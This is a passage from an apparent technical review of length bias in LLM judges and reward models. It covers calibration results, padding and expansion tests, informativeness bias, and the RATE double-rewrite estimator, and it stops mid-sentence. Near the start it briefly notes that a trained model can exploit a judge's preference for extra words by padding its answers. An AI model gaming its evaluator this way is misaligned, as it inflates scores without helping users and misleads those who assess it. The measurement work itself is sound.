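If people's choices are the standard, the judge that ignores length is biased, and correcting it means making it favour longer answers. The 65% judge predicts those choices perfectly, so it is better for forecasting which of two products users will choose. It is still biased if only content should count. The 50% judge is safer for training a model that shouldn't pad its answers, because a model can exploit any preference for extra words. Even then, people might choose the 200-word version because it is easier to follow, which is a real benefit that would count as bias under a standard based only on content.

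Matching people on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the comparisons are on open-ended questions and half on factual ones, and people choose the longer answer at the rates of 70% and 50% used earlier. A judge with 60% confidence in every longer answer would match the human average, but it would underrate longer answers by 10 points on open-ended questions and overrate them by 10 points on factual ones. Measuring the gap separately for each type of question would reveal these errors, and some attempts to correct reward models make the correction depend on the question.

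### How far one judge departed from human choices

The CallM researchers tested their approach with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. A second program corrects the judge's stated confidence without changing the judge. It receives that confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ, and uses labelled comparisons to learn where the confidence tends to be wrong. The researchers then measured the remaining error on prompts that the program hadn't seen.

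The table gives the largest error in any length group. To calculate a group's error, the researchers sort its comparisons by confidence, keep a running total of the gaps between confidence and the labels, and express the range of that total as a percentage of the number of comparisons. "Uniform rescaling" makes all the confidences more or less extreme by the same rule, regardless of length.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Original judge | Uniform rescaling | CallM | CallM told the groups |
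|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | The more helpful answer | 22.5 | 19.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | Users' votes | 16.2 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | Users' votes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | Verified correctness | 13.1 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | Experts' votes | 16.2 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The correction worked least well on MT-Bench, which has only 709 comparisons to learn from, while PKU and ArenaExpl have more than 50,000 each. The last column shows the results when the program also receives labels for the groups it is supposed to correct, including which answer is longer. These labels reduced the error on every dataset.

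Not all of the original error is related to length. On ArenaExpl, the judge's error was also about 16 when the researchers grouped comparisons by the order of the answers or by which company's model had written them. This suggests the judge is generally too confident. Uniform rescaling, which doesn't use length, removed over a quarter of the error on ArenaExpl. It removed only about an eighth on PKU, so more of the error there probably depends on how the two answers differ.

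The figures also don't show whether the judge favoured longer answers more or less than people did. If it favoured them less, the correction strengthened its preference for length. That would be right if human choices are the standard, but anyone using the method to discourage padding would get the opposite effect.

CallM also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. On RewardBench, where the labels record correctness rather than taste, accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. Some of this gain may be specific to the datasets, because the second program learns from labelled examples from the same collection. If correct answers in a collection tend to be longer, the program can exploit that pattern, which may not hold elsewhere. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* states that the method doesn't determine whether length causally influences the judge.

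### Starting from disagreements

*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from November 2026, first examines cases where people and the judge disagree, looking for features that could explain the judge's choices. It then takes cases where they agree, edits the answers to change one of those features, and counts how often the judge reverses its verdict to measure how strongly the feature affects it.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University used 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which the human assessments were unanimous and the judge disagreed. Unanimity matters because if the humans had split, the judge's choice would seem like another reasonable opinion. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list caused the most reversals, at 28.6% on average across judges and 39.4% for GPT-4o. The rate was 19.6%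 for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In separate tests that changed answer length, GPT-4o reversed its verdict 36.6% of the time.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It also needs a baseline, because judges sometimes change their verdict after a rewrite that alters nothing important, or when asked the same question twice. Only reversals above that rate are evidence that the judge is responding to length. The direction of the edit matters too, because a cut can remove a fact from the winning answer, and the judge may then be right to change its verdict. This could partly explain why GPT-4o looked almost neutral on Soumik's expanded answers but so unstable here. Another possible reason is that a reversal rate counts changes in both directions, while Soumik's measure lets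 preferences for longer and shorter answers cancel out.

Because the method starts from disagreements, it can miss mistakes that people and the judge share. If both take length as a sign of knowledge, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the case will not appear among the 1,830. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments made that mistake, so it may be common. Researchers can still expose a judge's response to length in such cases by editing the answers, but only if they already suspect length enough to test it.

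## What happens when a judge sees padded, expanded or shortened answers?

Researchers can edit answers to create cases that ordinary collections lack. The result depends on the kind of edit, because a judge may reward elaboration but penalise repetition.

### The repeated-list test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether three judges of the time preferred answers padded with repetition. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new list in front of the old one, so a five-item list grew to ten items. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version to the original.

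Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so an inability to call ties doesn't explain the failures. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's failure rate is wide, from about 1% to 28%.

These models are obsolete, but even for a current judge, passing the repeated-list test would rule out only a preference for crude padding. A judge that penalises obvious repetition more than it rewards length will pass and still favour subtler padding. Hu and colleagues' results with a later version of GPT-4 are compatible with this. When they pasted an answer three times, the judge usually preferred the single copy, but when they asked for a detailed answer instead, the judge preferred it to the ordinary one 65.8% of the time. A much smaller judge, Llama3-8B, gave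 the pasted answers a far higher win rate than GPT-4 did.

*BabelJudge* (2026) uses a modern version of the test, in which a program appends repeated sentences to an answer. The program only needs to find sentence boundaries, so it works the same way in every language, and it can't accidentally improve the original wording as a rewriting model might. But the repetition is still easy to spot.

### Expanding an answer without adding facts

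*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses subtler padding. It takes pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is correct and the other wrong, and has GPT-4o make only the wrong answer about 50% longer. GPT-4o is allowed to add redundant phrasing, restatements and elaborations, but no new facts or arguments. If the judge then picks the wrong answer more often, the rewrite caused the change, though the reason may be something other than length, such as smoother prose. Padding could also make the judge more accurate, because a longer explanation of a wrong answer gives it more chances to detect the mistake.

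Soumik uses both expanded and shortened answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions about mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then expanded its answers from an average of 64 words to 178. For another 25 pairs, a program cut comprehensive answers from an average of 485 words to 182, always at the end of a sentence.

The expansion bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer, minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count as zero. Truncation accuracy is the share of shortened pairs in which the judge picks the complete answer. Soumik predicts different results for three kinds of judge.

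| What the judge responds to | Expansion bias | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Positive | Close to 1 |
| Quality | Zero or negative | Close to 1 |
| Neither | Zero | About 0.5 |

The truncated pairs test whether a judge with no expansion bias is simply indifferent. The prediction of 0.5 assumes that an indifferent judge picks at random, since one that always called a tie would score 0. A judge that responded only to length would have an expansion bias of exactly +1.

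Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. The table shows the results for a basic prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a combined prompt that adds a rubric. The judge receives the combined prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and if the two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie.

| Judge | Basic prompt: expansion bias | Basic prompt: truncation accuracy | Step by step: expansion bias | Step by step: truncation accuracy | Combined: expansion bias | Combined: truncation accuracy |
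|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.46 | 1.00 | +0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.32 | 0.96 | +0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.26 | 0.92 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.06 | 0.96 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

No judge came close to responding to length alone. Soumik considers Claude the closest to a judge of quality, citing its expansion bias of −0.12 and truncation accuracy of 0.96. In the results table, 0.96 is Claude's accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, and its accuracy with the basic prompt is 1.00.

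Claude's expansion bias of −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. If there were no ties, the split would be 28 to 22, which could easily be chance. Llama's +0.44 would be a split of 36 to 14, which chance would rarely produce. Claude's preference also changed direction with the prompt, and under the combined prompt all five judges favoured longer answers.

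The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human choices from 58.0% to 69.5% on a sample of MT-Bench comparisons. A team that chose a prompt for its agreement with people could therefore end up with a judge that favours expanded answers more. The prompt may strengthen this preference because its rubric includes completeness, and a judge may mistake elaboration for completeness. But the rubric can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning without it moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26.

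Gemini's expansion was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was longer. A judge that always preferred the rewritten version would therefore pick the longer answer 34 times and the shorter one 16 times, for an expansion bias of +0.36. The results for Llama and Gemini Pro are close to this, so those judges may have been responding partly to something about the rewriting other than length.

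Tests of this kind also differ in which verdict they count as correct. Soumik expects a tie, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for stress-testing judges, requires the score to stay the same when only length changes. *BabelJudge* treats the padded answer as strictly worse. A judge that takes off a point for padding would pass *BabelJudge*'s test and fail the other two.

### Separating information from other qualities

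Hu and colleagues write their division of quality, into desirability (which doesn't depend on length) and information (which grows with it), as a sum:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the answer and $e$ is the evaluator. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. An answer that anyone could predict from the question would have little information mass.

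Length alone can't explain the results of one set of experiments, which varied the desirability of answers while keeping their length roughly the same. GPT-4 wrote biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or rambling answers, and each kind lost to its ordinary answers more often than it won. Answers written to a prompt for sound reasoning won more often than they lost.

Another set of answers varied in how much information they contained. The judge preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones in 16.0% of comparisons, and its detailed answers to its ordinary ones in 65.8%. When 25 people with expertise in language models made the same comparisons, the win rates were 10.8% and 61.6%. These experts penalised brevity more than the judge did and favoured detail slightly less. Ten reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest.

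These experiments show that information and other qualities both matter, but they don't show that the two can be added as in the formula, which puts a probability and an entropy on the same scale. Asking for detail changes both length and information, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Hu and colleagues came closer to separating them when they asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length and compared each range with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

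| Requested words | Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 434.8 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447.5 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456.3 | 67.0% |

The win rate falls in the last row even though the answers are longer, which is evidence that the judge doesn't always prefer more words. Entropy still rises there, so information mass can't explain the fall either. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers are less consistent. This is plausible, but they did not measure desirability separately in this comparison. Without that measurement, the theory could fit almost any pattern, because any rise could be attributed to information mass and any fall to lower desirability.

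### AdapAlpaca: comparing answers in the same length range

AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' modified version of AlpacaEval, uses these five sets of answers as references. The judge compares a 350-word answer from the tested model with GPT-4's answer of 200 to 400 words, and a 900-word answer with GPT-4's answer of 800 to 1,000 words.

The researchers tested GPT-4 with three prompts, including a "quality enhancement" prompt that asks for both more information and better reasoning. The table compares the judge's win rates with people's.

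| Prompt | AlpacaEval: judge | AlpacaEval: people | AdapAlpaca: judge | AdapAlpaca: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths roughly halved the gap between concise and detailed answers, from 50 to 27 points for the judge and from 51 to 26 for people. It also brought the judge's win rates to within about a point of people's. But after matching, the judge's win rates for two other models' concise answers fell, from 11.1% to 6.1% for Llama3-70B and from 13.2% to 7.4% for Qwen1.5-72B. If those answers had been losing because their opponents were longer, we would expect their win rates to rise.

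AdapAlpaca doesn't match lengths exactly, since a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range. It can also let padding go unpenalized. If a question needs 50 words and the tested model writes 900, its answer is compared with another of at least 800 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a particular length can change its quality.

They also used the method to examine direct preference optimisation, a way to train a model on preference data without a separate reward model. It made three Tülu 2 models' answers about 80 words longer and raised their AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points. On AdapAlpaca the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after matching, so most of it probably didn't come from comparing longer answers with shorter ones.

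### Is a preference for information a length bias?

Hu and colleagues count information as part of quality, but they designed AdapAlpaca to limit its effect. This makes sense for testing which model makes better use of a given number of words, but it may remove a real advantage when the goal is to find out which answer helps more.

If an evaluator rewards only information, adding words without information will not change its score, so it has no length bias by the fixed-content standard, even if it nearly always picks the longer answer. But it can still reward information the user doesn't need. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of prompts for which the ideal answer is short and gives only the minimum sufficient information. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs one word, and a paragraph on how the city was chosen may be accurate and informative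 but still unwanted. Preferring that paragraph would be a mistake about relevance, even if the same history were told in fewer words.

Extra information can also be false. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (April 2026) tests judges that receive an image, a question about it and two answers. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly explains that no name is visible, while the other gives an invented name and claims that it appears on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answers that the image doesn't show one.

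The study calls this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it adds more explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and was told to ignore correctness. People agreed with its choice for 91% of sampled pairs from one benchmark and 94% from another.

The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. The difference is the informativeness bias. They measured length bias the same way, by comparing accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with accuracy when they preferred the shorter one.

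The table gives both gaps in percentage points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 comparisons. The last column shows the length gap divided by the informativeness gap.

| Judge | Accuracy, preferred answer more informative | Accuracy, preferred answer less informative | Informativeness gap | Length gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 | 0.50 |
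| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o judged 66.5% of the pairs correctly overall, but it was usually wrong when the preferred answer was the less informative one. The overall accuracy obscures this serious weakness because only 32% of the pairs are of that kind. Removing the image reduced its accuracy by only about one point.

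A judge that ignores length can still have a large length gap. Suppose the preferred answer is the more informative one in 85% of the pairs where it is longer, but in only 30% of the pairs where it is shorter. If a judge has GPT-4o's two accuracies and responds only to informativeness, its length gap will be

$$59.0 \times (0.85 - 0.30) = 32.5$$

which is almost exactly GPT-4o's. The 85% and 30% are invented, but whatever the true shares are, they depend on the answers and not on the judge. If informativeness explained the whole length gap, the ratio in the last column should therefore be about the same for every judge. It is similar for three of them, but much lower for Gemini and somewhat higher for Phi. At least some of the judges are probably also responding to length or to something else that goes with it. The calculation is rough, because it treats one answer as simply more informative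 than the other and ignores by how much.

The study also tested whether informativeness bias is just length bias. GPT-4o padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, and the researchers kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. The informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini. Most of the gap therefore remained when the answers were nearly equal in length, though the padding may have contributed to the remaining gap by making the less informative answers look worse.

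The researchers conclude from this that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it held length fixed and measured the effect of informativeness. To show that length has no effect of its own, they would have had to hold informativeness fixed and vary length.

The study's proposed remedy, BIRCH, provides better evidence for the connection. The judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a reference answer, then compares the originals with that reference. This reduced GPT-4o's length gap from 32.9 to 20.3 points without changing the length of either answer, so over a third of the gap seems to have come from accepting details that the image didn't support. Gemini's length gap fell only from 9.9 to 9.2 points.

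### Keeping the question the same

The accuracy gap compares different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem in their maths test by using concise and verbose versions of the same correct solutions and counting how often each version beats a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, correct solution concise | Accuracy, correct solution verbose | Difference |
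|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while the four newer models did worse. The rewriting prompt included instructions to add explanation, thorough detail on each step and context, so the verbose solutions should have contained more information as well as more words. A general preference for more information or more words therefore doesn't easily explain the newer models' results, which could instead reflect a preference for concise mathematics or a penalty for something the rewriting introduced.

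*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones. The hardest pairs set a correct final answer with no reasoning against long, persuasive reasoning that is wrong. They come from problems for which none of the models that wrote the answers could produce a correct chain of reasoning. A judge that picks the wrong answer in one of these pairs may be responding to its length or detail, or may be unable to solve the problem.

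### Judging much longer documents

Most of these tests use answers of no more than a few hundred words, but people also use judges to assess long reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assembled six datasets with expert judgments on documents that average about 9,250 tokens. It divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) in each group.

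| Dataset | Material | Accuracy as documents get longer |
|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports in Chinese and English | Generally falls |
| SurGE | Scientific surveys | Generally falls |
| VerifyBench | Long reasoning with a final answer to check | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports in Chinese | Highest around the second-shortest group |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | Doesn't fall, and rises for some judges |
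| MA | Clinical systematic reviews | No consistent pattern |

These results show how well judges handle long documents, not whether they prefer them. Chen and colleagues sorted comparisons by the average length of the two documents, so a pair of equally long reports counts as long even though neither is longer than the other. The longer documents may also cover harder questions. Still, the results vary between datasets, so a finding from one kind of writing may not apply to another.

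The order of the documents can also strongly affect the verdict. When the researchers swapped the two pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 contradicted its earlier verdict in 10.6% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0%. Soumik's judges showed almost no preference for either position when comparing two identical answers. A padding test on long documents would therefore need to present every pair in both orders, or changes caused by position could be mistaken for an effect of length.

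In one failure Chen and colleagues describe, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics, but only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers attribute the high score to the response's apparent coverage. A single case can't show whether length, breadth or organisation raised the score, but this response was padded with relevant-looking information that didn't answer the question, which tests using repeated lists or fact-free expansions don't cover.

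## How can rewriting an answer twice isolate the effect of length?

A language model that lengthens an answer usually also corrects the spelling, tidies the formatting and smooths the style, and any of these changes could raise the score. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the model rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original length, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both should have the same incidental improvements, so the remaining difference in score should come from length.

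### Separate effects for short and long answers

RATE needs a yes-or-no attribute, so a researcher first picks a number of characters and calls every answer above it long ($W=1$) and every other answer short ($W=0$). The average treatment effect then combines two quantities:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]$$

The terms ATT and ATU come from medicine and stand for the average treatment effect on the treated and on the untreated. Here the ATT is how much the long answers gain from being long, and the ATU is how much the short answers would gain from becoming long. The two can differ a lot. Suppose 70% of the answers are short and would gain 1.0 point from lengthening, while the other 30% are long and would lose 0.2 points from shortening. The average treatment effect is then $0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times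 0.2 = 0.76$, which matches neither group's effect. A developer who worries that a model will learn to pad its short answers needs the ATU, and one who wants to know how many points long answers would lose if trimmed needs the ATT.

### Why one rewrite misleads

The obvious way to estimate these effects is to rewrite each answer once and compare it with the original. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original text has the attribute under test and also contains typos, and it scores −7.6. The rewrite removes the attribute, but it also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The attribute therefore seems to have an effect of

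$$-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

A second rewrite puts the attribute back. The typos stay fixed, and the score is still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives

$$-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

so the attribute made no difference, and the two points came from the typos.

A rewrite can also make length appear to raise a score when most of the gain comes from other changes. ELI5 collects answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and many are hastily typed. One short answer, about the controls in shooting games, begins without a capital letter and repeats a word. The reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.117. The lengthened version, in tidy prose, scored 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened again scored 0.147. Most of the gain, 0.030 of 0.038, therefore remained after the extra length was removed.

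Fein and colleagues found that four newer reward models did worse with verbose solutions in a maths test. The test used a single rewrite, so its results could include the effects of anything else the rewriting model changed.

### The estimator

Write $y^{+}$ for a lengthened version of answer $y$ and $y^{-}$ for a shortened one. Two signs mean two rewrites in that order, so $y^{+-}$ is an answer that the model lengthened and then shortened. RATE calculates one difference for each answer:

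$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i, y_i^{+}) - R(x_i, y_i^{+-}) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is short} \\ R(x_i, y_i^{-+}) - R(x_i, y_i^{-}) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is long} \end{cases}$$

Each line subtracts the shorter rewrite's score from the longer one's. The original's score doesn't appear because the original only supplies the text to rewrite. Averaging $\delta_i$ over the short answers estimates the ATU, over the long answers the ATT, and over all answers the ATE.

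The same design works for a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them. The researcher shows the judge both rewrites and records how often it picks the longer one.

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, which cost about $60. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. They recommend reading samples and adjusting the instructions until the rewrites change the intended attribute.

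### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They write an answer as a function of three kinds of feature, $Y = Y(W, Z, \xi)$. $W$ is the attribute being tested, $Z$ covers features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and $\xi$ covers off-target features that rewriting may alter, such as spelling and grammar.

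The first assumption is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite:

$$\text{rewrite of } Y(W,Z,\xi) \;\overset{d}{=}\; Y(1-W, Z, \tilde{\xi}), \qquad \tilde{\xi} \sim P_{\text{Re}}$$

The rewrite switches the attribute from $W$ to $1-W$. $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The assumption is that the off-target features of the result come from one distribution, $P_{\text{Re}}$, whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same change every time. The assumption holds if it fixes 80% of typos in both directions, but not if it fixes 90% when lengthening and 50% when shortening.

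The second assumption is that off-target features add to the reward without interacting with anything else:

$$R(X, Y) = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, \xi)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the reward that depends on the attribute and the unaltered features, and $g$ is the part that depends on the off-target features.

The assumption would fail if, for example, an evaluator penalized missing paragraph breaks more in a long answer than in a short one. If the rewriter always adds the breaks, RATE would measure the effect of length in well-formatted text and miss the extra penalty for length in the original, unformatted answers.

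Under the second assumption, the difference for each answer is

$$\delta = \underbrace{f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)}_{\text{effect of length}} + \underbrace{g(x,\tilde{\xi}_{\text{long}}) - g(x,\tilde{\xi}_{\text{short}})}_{\text{off-target difference}}$$

where $\tilde{\xi}_{\text{long}}$ and $\tilde{\xi}_{\text{short}}$ are the off-target features of the longer and shorter rewrites. Under the first assumption, both come from the same distribution, so the off-target difference averages zero over many answers, though not for each one. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in principle. Whether they hold for length is an empirical matter.

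### Two tests with a known answer of zero

One test looked at whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. In the examples Reber and colleagues print, only the reviews that begin with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "tilte" and "yoru", so anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the reward model lowers a review's score for beginning with a vowel.

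One of these reviews begins with "I" and scores 0.0520. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Had it not been" and corrected the typos in that sentence only. The score rose to 0.0618. The second rewrite begins with "If" and scores 0.0620. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives an effect of −0.0098, and subtracting it from the second rewrite's gives +0.0002. Most of the typos remain, but they are the same in both rewrites, so they don't affect the second comparison.

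The other test estimated the effect of length on the sentiment classifier described earlier, whose scores should hardly depend on length. It resampled the reviews to vary the share of long ones that were positive from half to all. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout, but the naive estimate did not. A similar test, with ArmoRM as the evaluator, resampled 5,148 answers to make helpfulness and complexity more closely correlated. Nobody knows the true effect in that case, but RATE's estimate was stable, as it should be if it measures a property of the evaluator rather than of the collection of answers.

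These tests show that RATE can avoid finding an effect where none exists. The right answer in the first two is zero or close to it, so those two can't show that RATE detects a real effect. A rewriter that failed to change the attribute would also produce an estimate near zero, so the vowel test would not reveal that failure. In two of the four printed examples of misspelled reviews, the version that should have lost its initial vowel still starts with one. Failed rewrites are easier to spot for length, because a program can count the words.

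### How much length bias remained

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three open reward models from 2024, all now dated: ArmoRM, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. FsfairX had a reputation for length bias, and the software company NCSOFT had built the OffsetBias model to correct several supposed biases in FsfairX, including that one.

For FsfairX, the naive estimate of length's effect was larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be largely an artefact of naive measurement, because longer answers in the evaluation data were also better in other ways. On this evidence, NCSOFT's model had removed a length bias that was smaller than its developers thought, but it had also started to penalise complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and no penalty for complexity.

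The penalty for complexity could partly be a penalty for length. When GPT-4o made one answer more complex, it turned "to generate electricity" into a wordier phrase about the purpose of electricity generation, and the next rewrite changed it back. The complex version was therefore wordier than the second rewrite, so rewriting twice didn't cancel this difference. But RATE found almost no effect of length in NCSOFT's model, which counts against this explanation.

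A second rewrite also greatly changed the estimates for ArmoRM on ELI5. Reber and colleagues list the scores of eight randomly chosen answers, four short and four long. Most of these scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17. The table gives the average effect of length calculated from them.

| Original answers | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short | +0.029 | +0.004 |
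| Four long | +0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | +0.019 | +0.002 |

The longer version scores higher in all eight cases with one rewrite, but with two it scores higher in five and lower in three. Eight answers are far too few to estimate how length affects ArmoRM's scores, but the pattern is consistent with Reber and colleagues' finding from the full collection that the two methods give drastically different results.

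After GPT-4o lengthened the short answers and then shortened them again, they scored 0.025 higher on average than the originals. An estimate based on a single rewrite counts that improvement as an effect of length, which explains the difference.

### When longer means more content

Typos are an easy case because a model is unlikely to put them back once a rewrite has removed them. Content is harder because lengthening an answer tends to add it and shortening an answer tends to delete it. That would violate the assumption that changes to anything other than length don't depend on whether the rewrite lengthens or shortens the answer.

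Whether this distorts the estimate depends on what the second rewrite does. Evaluator A, from the earlier example, adds 2 to an answer's score for each correct point and ignores length, so the correct estimate of the effect of length on its scores is 0.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 2 correct points | 200 words, 3 correct points | 100 words, 3 correct points | 2 | 0 |
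| 100 words, 2 correct points | 200 words, 3 correct points | 100 words, 2 correct points | 2 | 2 |
| 200 words, 4 correct points | 100 words, 3 correct points | 200 words, 3 correct points | 2 | 0 |
| 200 words, 4 correct points | 100 words, 3 correct points | 200 words, 4 correct points | 2 | 2 |

Rewriting twice gives the correct estimate in the first and third rows, where the change in content persists. It doesn't help in the other two, where the change in content reverses when the change in length does. Evaluator B, which gives 0.04 points per word, would get the correct estimate of 4 in every row.

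One way to check the rewrites is to compare the original's score with that of the second rewrite, which has the same length. Reber and colleagues use this comparison to show that off-target changes occur. However, it detects only changes that persist, which RATE already corrects. In the second and fourth rows, the final version matches the original exactly, so the rewrites would pass the check even though the estimate is wrong.

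In GPT-4o's actual rewrites, some content added by the first rewrite remains after the second. One ELI5 answer explains in about 70 words why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The lengthened version, at about 117 words, fixes a garbled clause and adds a sentence saying that the pull between opposing muscles creates tension, which the original only implies. The final version has about 56 words but keeps both the fix and the added explanation. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. The estimated effect of length changes sign, from +0.013 with one rewrite to −0.011 with two. Adding this answer to the eight in the earlier table would lower the two-rewrite average from +0.0020 to +0.0006.

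The second rewrite may also fail to restore content that the first one deleted. In Reber and colleagues' test of helpfulness, one original answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s with their artists. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to one sentence that named no songs. Asked to make that sentence more helpful, it wrote a cheerful introduction to a list, but no list. The rewriter didn't see the user's question, so it had little information to work from. The estimated effect of helpfulness fell from 0.043 with one rewrite to 0.009 with two, which is surely too low. For length, the same loss would be an advantage, because it would leave two versions with equally little content.

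Other content probably does come and go. A model that shortens an answer has to drop something, and the sentences it has just added may be the most dispensable. A model that lengthens a short answer may supply the same well-known facts that the original contained. In general, if lengthening and shortening lead to different off-target features, the estimate settles on

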